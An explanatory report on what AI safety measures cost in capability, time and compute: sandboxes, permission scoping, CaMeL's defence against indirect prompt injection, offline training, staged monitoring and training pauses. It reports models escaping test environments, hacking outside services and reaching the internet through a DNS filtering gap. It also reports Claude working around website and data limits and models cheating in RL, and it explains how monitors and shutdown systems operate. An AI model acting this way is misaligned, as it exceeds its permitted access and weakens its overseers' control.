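Mistakes in a training-data filter are harder to correct than mistakes in an output filter. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch by retraining only the classifier. A developer who removes too much biology from the training data has to at least partly retrain the main model. Sharma and colleagues cite this inflexibility as a reason to prefer classifiers. Filtering the training data also makes it harder to offer verified users access to the knowledge, because the model lacks it for everyone. Shilov and colleagues' method, which stores the dangerous knowledge in separate parameters, could in principle let a developer keep a second version of the model for approved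 users.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A legitimate researcher can therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by supplying the relevant papers, but removing training data gives much weaker protection when an agent can search the internet.

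## Sandboxes, restricted tools and no live internet

An agent with a search tool can look up what developers removed from its training data, and an agent that can run commands can act without writing anything an output filter would block. Developers therefore also restrict what agents can access. These restrictions don't change what the model knows, so they mostly hurt performance by preventing agents from finishing tasks, adding steps and interrupting work.

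### What developers restrict

A sandbox usually limits an agent's access to files and the network. Permission systems limit the tools it can call and the credentials it can use, such as passwords and access keys. Each restriction can stop a task, slow it down or leave part of it to a person.

| Restriction | How a task can fail | How it can take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Files: access to one folder only | The fault is in a shared library outside the folder | The user copies files in and results out |
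| Network: no internet, or approved sites only | The job needs data that nobody has downloaded | The agent rewrites code it could have downloaded |
| Credentials: no key to live systems | The agent cannot install the program it has written | A person carries out the last step |
| Tool calls: a rule checks each one | The rule forbids sending a file outside the company | The agent waits for someone to approve the call |

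*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides tool permissions more finely. A developer can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may call them, which recipients, files or amounts it may specify, how much of the result the model reads, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. For example, an agent paying an invoice could have a payment tool that works only for that supplier and that sum. These limits should block less legitimate work than removing the tool, but they have to be set for each task. Software can derive them from the user's request, but an ambiguous request may produce the wrong limits, and a manipulated prompt may result in broader permissions than the developer intended.

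The damage also depends on what happens after the system blocks a call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose such a system raises a false alarm on a share q of harmless calls, independently each time. Over a task of n calls, the chance of losing the task is

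1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each call has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ends the task, about 18 per cent of 200-call tasks would be ended by mistake. Blocking only the suspicious call and letting the agent continue might lose far fewer tasks at the same error rate. Ending the task makes more sense for a suspected sandbox escape than for a routine permission error.

### Blocked tasks and mishandled tasks

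When an agent completes fewer tasks under a restriction, some of the missing tasks may have become impossible, while others remained possible but the agent handled them worse. Let s be the share of tasks that the policy rules out, and b the unrestricted agent's success rate on those tasks. Let a₀ and a₁ be its success rates on the remaining tasks without and with the restriction. The total loss is

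s × b + (1 − s) × (a₀ − a₁)

Suppose a policy rules out 10 of 100 tasks, and the unrestricted agent would have completed 8 of them. On the other 90, the agent completes 72 without the policy and 68 with it. The total loss is 12 points, of which 8 come from tasks the policy rules out and 4 from worse performance on tasks it allows. A better model might recover the 4 points, but recovering the other 8 requires a different policy. Some of those 8 may be tasks the developer meant to prevent, and these should not count as collateral loss.

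For this calculation, researchers have to decide before the experiment which tasks the policy rules out. If they infer this only from the agent's failures, they may mistake a poor plan for an impossible task. They also need to check whether the agent obeyed the restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on the data it could reach. An agent that does this in an experiment may complete tasks the policy should have ruled out, making the measured loss of capability smaller than it would be if the restriction worked.

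### CaMeL and prompt injection

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts how an agent chooses its tool calls. It protects against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. An ordinary agent reads the document and then decides what to do next, so the hidden text can influence its decision. CaMeL separates the two jobs:

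1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that sets out the tool calls. It never sees the contents of untrusted documents.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to privileged tools, reads those documents and does work such as summarising them.
3. A separate layer runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before each tool call.

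If a user asks to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result. Hidden text in the notes could still corrupt the summary or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it could not add a new call that sends the notes to someone else.

The privileged model plans without seeing what the tools return, so it needs to know the format of their output in advance. If a calendar tool returns dates in an unexpected form, the program may fail where an ordinary agent would have looked at the result and adjusted. A model that is better at programming would make this mistake less often. But a request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her latest email" conflicts with the design itself, because the necessary actions appear only in text that the privileged model is not allowed to read.

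The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services, and plants malicious instructions in some of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo.

CaMeL also uses many more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured tokens per task on AgentDojo with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence. The paper's own defence, a "Sanitizer" that cleans the text returned by tools, used 0.51 times the input tokens and 2.67 times the output tokens, and the paper describes its security as similar or better.

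Suppose an undefended agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. At the median ratios, CaMeL would multiply the bill by about 2.8 and the Sanitizer by about 1.2. If the undefended agent wrote 5,000 tokens instead, CaMeL's multiplier would barely change, but the Sanitizer's would rise to about 2.1. The measurements leave out the tokens used for tool documentation and come from one fairly old model, so a developer using a current model would need to measure the overhead again.

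### CaMeL with several agents

In many newer systems, one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole system, because one agent can pass on untrusted data that the next agent treats as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

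The researchers tested multi-CaMeL with five models from different families on two benchmarks, AssetOpsBench and MultiAgentDojo, their own extension of AgentDojo to systems with several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL for each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL therefore appears to add almost nothing to security over separate copies, but the averages understate its protection against an attacker who knows the design, because the researchers also built an attack that succeeded against separate copies.

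Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and it was modest for the strongest. If the design had made a large share of the benchmark tasks impossible, even the strongest model would have lost many of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Most of the weaker models' loss therefore probably came from worse handling of tasks that were still possible. Five models from different families cannot establish a precise trend, since they differ in more than capability. A benchmark with more open-ended requests might also contain many more tasks that the design makes impossible.

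Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without security policies, reasoning that any set of policies would be arbitrary and that the results would depend on which set they chose. The measured loss therefore comes from separating planning from data, and doesn't include tasks that a real company's rules would block. A bank that forbids its agents to email account data to unapproved addresses would have to add the loss from that rule.

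A smaller experiment applied CaMeL to each agent in a system that uses GPT-5.2 to answer questions from a database. The attack failed in all five trials, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 100 per cent. Five trials are very few, since an attack that works 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing in all five. The perfect accuracy also suggests that the questions were easy, which would make a small loss of capability hard to detect.

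### Giving agents only the permissions they need

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program or person should have only the authority a task requires. Companies mostly assign permissions by job role instead, because nobody could issue an employee new ones for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. A system can therefore work out an agent's permissions from its role, the company's policy and the task.

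The paper argues that this protection should hold as agents become more capable, because no agent can misuse a credential it never received. Greater capability also doesn't help an agent finish a task if the system wrongly withholds a credential the task requires. Better models should reduce the planning failures under CaMeL, but developers have to reduce mistaken denials by improving the permission system.

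Another approach leaves all the tools in place and tries to influence which one the agent picks. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested labels showing how much authority each tool carries. For instance, the labels might show that one database tool can only read records while another can also delete them. As a control, the researchers added irrelevant information in the same format, to separate the effect of the labels' content from that of a longer tool description.

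The privilege labels reduced premature use of overly powerful tools in every model that had this problem at a measurable rate, while the irrelevant labels did not. Combining the privilege labels with an instruction to use the least powerful suitable tool was consistently more effective. Labels can't make a task impossible, since the agent keeps every tool, but they could lower the completion rate if the agent persists with a tool too weak for the job. The researchers therefore measured completion together with tool choice and also studied what agents do after a tool fails.

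Developers can also train restraint into the model. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in a command-line terminal and in environments using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They defined in advance how much authority was sufficient for each task. Automatic checks scored whether the agent finished the task, whether it left the system in the right state and whether it attempted anything prohibited. Training penalised the use of more authority than the task needed.

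In a follow-up study of 400 tasks, training reduced the rate of excess-authority events by 6.99 percentage points, or about 28 events, while maintaining earlier capabilities. A small loss of capability could still have gone undetected. If Tu and Tu tested capability once on each of those 400 tasks, and training changed the result on 8 per cent of them, an unchanged average would rule out only losses above about 2.3 points. They recommend this training as an additional layer, not a replacement for permission checks and sandboxes. Withholding a credential still limits a system in unfamiliar situations, where a trained preference can fail.

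Few of these results are comparable, because researchers have not agreed how to score a permission system. *Authorization Architectures* recommends reporting the share of attacks prevented along with wrongly denied requests, delay and the burden on users.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish a model's score on the same benchmark with and without tools such as web search and code execution. The gap gives a rough estimate of how much capability the model would lose without any of these tools. For example, a hypothetical model might score 70 per cent with search and code execution and 55 per cent with neither. A sandbox that allows only code execution should lower its score by no more than 15 points, since the model still has one of its tools.

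Testing the model with each tool alone would narrow the estimate. Suppose it scores 70 per cent with both tools, 66 with code alone, 65 with search alone and 55 with neither. Removing search lowers the score by 4 points and removing code lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 15, because each tool can partly make up for the loss of the other. A developer who measured the two restrictions separately and added the results would underestimate the effect of imposing both.

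The gap between a model's scores with and without tools can overstate how much useful ability it loses under restrictions. A model with web search may find the benchmark's answers online, which raises its score without showing any skill that users need. A model trained with tools throughout RL may do unusually badly when a tester removes them. A developer may also allow more tokens or attempts when the model has tools, so the gap includes the effect of extra computation.

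In other cases a restriction reduces capability by more than the gap. A model told that it has no search tool answers from memory, but an agent whose searches keep failing may spend its whole token budget retrying and never answer. A badly designed restriction can therefore do more damage than removing the tool. Question-and-answer benchmarks can also understate the loss, because a model can at least attempt their questions without help. An agent asked to correct a customer's record in a database can do nothing without access to it, whatever the gap on a science test.

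### When a sandbox saves time

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run commands or change files. A sandbox can make many of these requests unnecessary, because a mistake inside it cannot damage anything outside. The sandbox may then increase the agent's capability.

Suppose an agent without a sandbox stops 20 times during a job and waits an average of 2 minutes each time for approval, or 40 minutes in total. In a sandbox, it stops only when it needs access to something outside, which happens 3 times and takes 6 minutes in total. Even if the restrictions add 10 minutes of work, the job finishes 24 minutes sooner. Fewer requests may also improve oversight, since a person who has to approve dozens of harmless commands is likely to stop reading them carefully.

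Whether the sandbox saves time depends on what it is compared with. In this example, the job takes 16 minutes longer in the sandbox than with an unrestricted agent that never asks for approval. A company that would never allow such an agent on its systems should compare the sandbox with supervised use. A hobbyist who already lets an agent run unsupervised would see only the delay. To show a saving, a study should measure the total time to finish the job rather than just count requests for approval, because a user may be able to do other work while waiting, and a sandboxed agent may make more failed attempts.

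OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the same effect on a larger scale. After a security incident in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The new restrictions made work slower than it had been before July, but they allowed some work that would have been impossible if everything had stayed switched off.

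### OpenAI's offline training environment

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It also isolated riskier work from the internet so that a single breach would not be enough for a model to escape. The strictest rules applied to its upcoming Astra models and to all cybersecurity-related work.

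By mid-August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environment, and safety and alignment research had priority for the move. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much of the cost and delay came from isolation, and it reported no change in any benchmark score.

In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training reached the internet, and OpenAI again paused its most advanced training. On 23 October, the company announced that its frontier models would train without live internet access. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. OpenAI intends to keep the rule until it has better safeguards.

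林 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, writes that the change applies to RL and that most evaluations also block the live internet. Pretraining already uses stored text, so the change affects the stage in which models practise using tools. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, notes that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

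OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from the ones in which customers use released models, so the rule does not directly restrict customers. Any loss to customers would come from what the models failed to learn, which depends on how closely the stored web resembles the real one. According to 林, models can practise searching, browsing and using web applications offline. They may get less practice with pages that change between visits, or with sites that respond in ways nobody recorded.

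Training on a stored web could also help because every attempt at a task finds the same pages. Differences in reward are then more likely to reflect the model's choices than a site outage. This consistency would benefit the algorithm that DeepSeek used, which compares several attempts at the same question. It is unclear whether this outweighs the loss of realistic practice. Neither Constantin nor Kitson reports measuring how the change affected the models' capability.

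Measuring the effect would require training one version of a model on the live web and another on the stored copy, then testing each version on both.

| | Tested on the live web | Tested on the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the live web | Φ(live, live) | Φ(live, stored) |
| Trained on the stored copy | Φ(stored, live) | Φ(stored, stored) |

The performance users lose is Φ(live, live) − Φ(stored, live), because their agents work on the live web. A laboratory that trains and tests entirely offline observes only Φ(stored, stored), which could stay high while performance on real websites fell. OpenAI could not run the full comparison on a frontier model without restoring the access it had just removed. It could use a smaller model with weak hacking skills, but the result might not carry over to a model that uses the web in more sophisticated ways.

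OpenAI also used hundreds of billions of tokens to test the new environment. Teams of its strongest models looked for ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. At an assumed 10 dollars per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost 3 million dollars. That is a modest sum for a company training frontier models, but it will recur, since OpenAI expects future models to find flaws nobody knows about yet. The estimate leaves out the cost of the engineers who built and repaired the environment.

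### Anthropic's offline evaluations

Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, links the decision to cases in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

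Testing Claude without live internet access may make Anthropic's estimates of its abilities less accurate, but it should not change the abilities themselves, because the model does not learn from an evaluation. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of a set of research tasks on the live web but 62 per cent offline, because some of the pages it needs are missing. Users would lose nothing, since they still have the live web, but a safety team that relied on the offline figure would underestimate what the agent could do after release, including anything dangerous that depends on finding information online.

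Scores from before and after 9 October may also not be comparable on tests that involve browsing. If a new model scores 3 points higher offline than its predecessor did on the live web, the true improvement could be larger or smaller than 3 points. Anthropic could separate the improvement from the effect of the restriction by running the older model again offline. That model's live-web results are already on record, so the rerun would need no training or live access and would give a direct estimate of how much the restriction changes its scores.

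## Monitoring overhead and development delays

Isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July and September 2026, so laboratories also monitor their models during training and testing. Sometimes they stop work until their safeguards improve. Neither measure changes the model's weights, so its test scores stay the same. But the laboratory uses more computing power and staff time, and releases its models later.

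### How OpenAI's staged monitoring works

Until August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The broader system that OpenAI described on 18 August has three stages:

1. Activation classifiers, detectors that read the model's internal activity, check every token it generates.
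2. When they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Each further investigator is more sophisticated and uses more computing power.
3. If a violation of a critical security boundary looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

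OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone decides to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision.

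OpenAI requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities and extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

The first stage probably uses little computing power, like the probe in Anthropic's output filter, so most of the overhead would come from the investigators. An overhead of 20 per cent could mean that 5 per cent of activity reaches them and that examining it takes four times the computing power originally used. In that case, halving the share sent to them would halve the overhead. A security test, in which the model is supposed to attack something, presumably sets off the detectors more often than a mathematics task with a calculator. That would help explain why the overhead OpenAI reports varies so much between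 workloads.

Anthropic's newer output filter adds only about 1 per cent overhead, but it checks a single exchange for forbidden content, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an agent through hours of work. The two percentages therefore don't show which company's monitoring is more efficient.

### The base of the 20 per cent estimate

OpenAI put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Let m be the share of the laboratory's total computing power that goes to monitored inference. Monitoring then takes

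0.2 × m

of the total. If monitored inference is half of everything the laboratory runs, monitoring takes 10 per cent of its computing power. If it is a tenth, monitoring takes 2 per cent. OpenAI did not disclose m, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate the overhead for the company as a whole.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the base correctly but then writes of dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. That is too high even for a cluster that runs nothing except monitored inference. For every 100 units of inference there would be 20 of monitoring, which is a sixth of the 120 in use.

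Within an RL run, the percentage also applies only to inference, which generates the attempts at each task, and not to the weight updates that follow. If generation takes 70 per cent of the run's computing power and updates take 30, a 20 per cent overhead for monitoring the attempts increases the computing power needed for the whole run by 14 per cent.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows what a disclosure could look like, using an invented breakdown of a laboratory's computing power: 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for safeguard classifiers, 64 per cent for capabilities research, 4 per cent for other research and 7 per cent idle. If half of the capabilities research were monitored inference, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would take 6.4 per cent of the company's total computing power. Because the breakdown is invented, this figure is not evidence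 about OpenAI.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. The main purpose is to let companies prove they are keeping to limits on AI research, but the same reports could supply an actual value for m if they listed monitored inference as a separate item.

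Although monitoring leaves a finished model's scores alone, it can lower the scores of the next model if the laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose monitoring takes 10 per cent of the total and the company cuts every training run by the same proportion. On a test where each doubling of training computation adds 4 points, the next model would lose

4 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.6 points

Few experiments could detect a loss that small. A company that can buy more chips would lose money instead, and a company with idle chips might lose almost nothing.

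### Costs outside the estimate

The 20 per cent covers only computing power. Engineers also had to build the detectors and investigators and connect them to each training and testing system, and must update these tools as models change. OpenAI has acknowledged "substantial engineering work" on the security of its research environments, but has not given a separate figure for the work on monitoring.

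Staff also have to answer the alarms. If the system pages three people ten times a day and each of them spends half an hour on every alarm, the laboratory loses 15 hours of skilled work daily. Those people would often be the ones best placed to improve the monitor. The training run continues while they investigate, so clearing an alarm in time uses no computing power beyond what the monitor used.

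An alarm that reviewers can't clear within 30 minutes causes a greater loss, because the run pauses. If that happens four times in a 30-day run and each pause lasts six hours, the run stops for 24 of its 720 hours, or 3.3 per cent. If the chips sit idle, the company loses that computing power on top of the 20 per cent. If it can lend them to another project, it loses only time. A limit longer than 30 minutes would reduce these pauses but give a misbehaving agent longer to act.

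Control Room could also cause delays. OpenAI connected it to every research inference workload and designed it to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This is sensible, since an agent could otherwise escape control by disabling it, but a fault could stop research across the company for as long as it lasts.

Monitoring may also save computing power by alerting researchers early when a model has found a way to cheat during an RL run, so they can fix the problem sooner. Such a run can otherwise waste a great deal of computing power before anyone notices. OpenAI's estimate doesn't subtract any such savings.

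An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost of the monitoring reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers, as The Next Web reports. Customers may still be affected indirectly if the monitoring leaves OpenAI with less computing power for improving its products.

The estimate is hard to judge because OpenAI published it without saying how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches or how often its alarms are false. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They could usefully report the overhead and the detection rate for the same workloads. The August estimate also describes a system that OpenAI was still expanding, so it may not hold for the monitoring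 now in use.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Four interruptions at two laboratories became public between August and November.

| Laboratory | Work affected | Length or dates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
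| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

During its pause in August, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It gave no date for resuming the largest run. Sam Altman, its chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Users therefore noticed nothing at the time. If a model is delayed the following year, they will be unable to tell how much of the delay the pause caused.

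TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model in the September incident found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites. The resulting pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause and the two-week pause in August covered different work, so their sum is not the delay to any particular model.

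Anthropic planned its delay, which its chief executive announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

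To measure any of these delays properly, a researcher would need to know when the work would have gone ahead without the safeguards. Let t_s be the date on which the safeguards are ready and t_r the date on which everything else is. The delay due to safety is

d = max(0, t_s − t_r)

If the chips and data for a training run are ready on 29 November but the safeguards are not ready until 10 January, the safeguards delay the run by six weeks. If the chips instead arrive late, on 20 December, the safeguards account for only three of those weeks. Preparing safeguards alongside the other work can eliminate the delay they cause, even when the preparation takes months. Companies rarely publish the date on which a run could have started without the safeguards, and they may have reason to describe an ordinary schedule slip as caution, or the reverse.

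Some of these delays could become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a standard to build toward. By the formula above, the documentation delays a run only if it is unfinished when the run is otherwise ready. But evidence about how a model behaves during training cannot exist before the training starts, so some waiting may be hard to avoid.

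### Why calendar delay is not capability delay

A calendar delay is the time by which a laboratory postpones a piece of work. A capability delay is the time by which AI systems reach a given level of ability later than they otherwise would. Lifland uses the second idea to define "pacing", which means intervening to delay the development of AI at a given capability level. If T(k) is the date on which systems would reach level k without the intervention and T′(k) the date with it, the capability delay is

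T′(k) − T(k)

Research usually continues during a calendar delay, so the postponed run starts with better methods. Suppose a 90-day pretraining run starts 42 days late. If researchers find improvements during the delay that cut the necessary computation by 10 per cent, the run takes 81 days and the model is 33 days late instead of 42. The company can also use the idle chips for experiments or for more RL on its existing model, which may recover some of the remaining time.

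A delay can also cause further delays. A laboratory that misses its reserved time on a large cluster might have to wait months for another slot. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and an unfinished model can't help with it, so postponing one model could slow work on its successor.

The size of the delay depends on the capability level k. A laboratory's best model in March might be a month behind where it would otherwise have been, even if better methods close most of that gap by the following year. The delay in March matters to someone choosing a model then, while someone worried about a dangerous level of ability that is still far off cares about the later delay.

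### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The day after Anthropic announced that it would postpone the pretraining run by six weeks, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median delay was only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimated delay of 2 to 3 days depends strongly on the assumption that Anthropic's research and development continue. If all progress had stopped, the delay would have been about six weeks. Spread evenly over those six weeks, the estimated delay is equivalent to progress running 5 to 7 per cent slower than normal. This conversion is only an illustration, because the model simulates how AI progress feeds back into AI research.

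The same modelling gives much larger effects for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to develop better ones. Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggested that legislation could start with 60 to 90 days. The table shows the median delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

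| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait thus delays these milestones several times as much as the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities. This is probably because the postponement happens once, while the waiting period applies to each new model and holds back the use of AI that would speed up research. The 14-day result assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, which goes well beyond a single experiment. For the longer period, the forecasters assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Lifland also describes those results as highly uncertain medians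 of wide distributions.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI systems begin improving themselves, so the waits would total 84 days. They would delay capabilities by the full 84 days only if all progress stopped during each wait, but Anthropic's rule would let researchers continue using the previous model.

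Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other decisions. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would slow the research that the estimate assumes will continue. Together, these measures could therefore delay dangerous capabilities by more than 3 days. The AI Futures Project also favours a far longer slowdown, and a low figure helps its case that Anthropic should do more, which is a reason to examine the assumptions. However, the group's estimates for the waiting periods are fairly favourable to Amodei's proposal.

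Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week postponement could cut Anthropic's lead in releasing its next model by about half, yet hardly change when AI becomes dangerous. An estimate of how far the delay sets Anthropic back would start with the six weeks and subtract the time the company recovers through continued research. The 2 to 3 days are an estimate of how much extra time the delay gives everyone to prepare.

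Restricting research has a much larger modelled effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. In their example, the laboratory moves most of the computing power freed by the cap to serving customers. Its current products could get faster or cheaper while its future models arrived later, so the loss in capability would depend on whether one measured the laboratory's present service or its rate of progress.

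## How reported costs affect what laboratories adopt

Laboratories mostly decide for themselves whether to accept delays and overheads like these. Many researchers expect them to adopt safeguards with small drawbacks and leave out those with large ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) state as a general rule that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is simple to add to existing training and does little damage to general capabilities. They cite no evidence for the rule, and the decisions AI companies have publicly explained only partly support it.

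### The decision behind the claim

Tice and colleagues were arguing for their own technique. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned one 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with them. A large gap remained after both models went through the same instruction and safety training.

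The technique lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the documents appeared in training. Adding them only in the last 1 per cent of base training lowered the score by about 2 points. This worked nearly as well in the finished models, which chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout. A developer can also apply this version to a model it has already pretrained. Under the rule, laboratories should be most likely to adopt this version.

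But the rule leaves out what a safeguard is worth. A developer acting purely in its own interest would adopt one if

B + R + L > C + E

where B is the value to the developer of the harm prevented, R is the gain in reputation, L is the legal penalties avoided, C is the value of the lost capability and E is the cost of building and running the safeguard, all in money. Cheap safeguards have an advantage when everything on the left is equal, which it seldom is. A security incident can raise a company's estimate of B overnight, and a new law can raise L from nothing.

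C also depends on what rivals do. A two-point loss matters little if every competitor accepts the same one, but much more if customers can switch to a model without it. A company acts on its estimate of C, and the error in that estimate may be larger than C itself.

### Where cost seems to have mattered

DeepSeek kept its language consistency reward, despite slightly lower coding scores, because people prefer readable output. Presumably it would have dropped the reward if the loss had been large. Readable reasoning also made the product better, so we can learn little from this case about safeguards that mainly benefit overseers or the public.

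Anthropic's output filters provide the best documented example. Cunningham and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computing overhead and refusals of the first system "limited the deployment viability". For its successors, they set each main classifier's threshold to flag about 0.1 per cent of the WildChat conversations, so they had decided how much over-refusal to accept before they tested the filters' resistance to attack. The paper does not give the highest overhead Anthropic would have accepted, and researchers introducing a replacement have some reason to stress the faults of the old system.

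This example also shows how the decision to adopt a safeguard can lead to its low cost, rather than the reverse. Anthropic wanted to use the classifiers and put a lot of work into reducing their cost. If companies generally do this, adopted safeguards will tend to cost less because companies chose them and then worked to reduce their cost. A survey comparing the costs of adopted and neglected safeguards would then exaggerate how much cost influenced the choice.

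### Costly safeguards that laboratories adopted anyway

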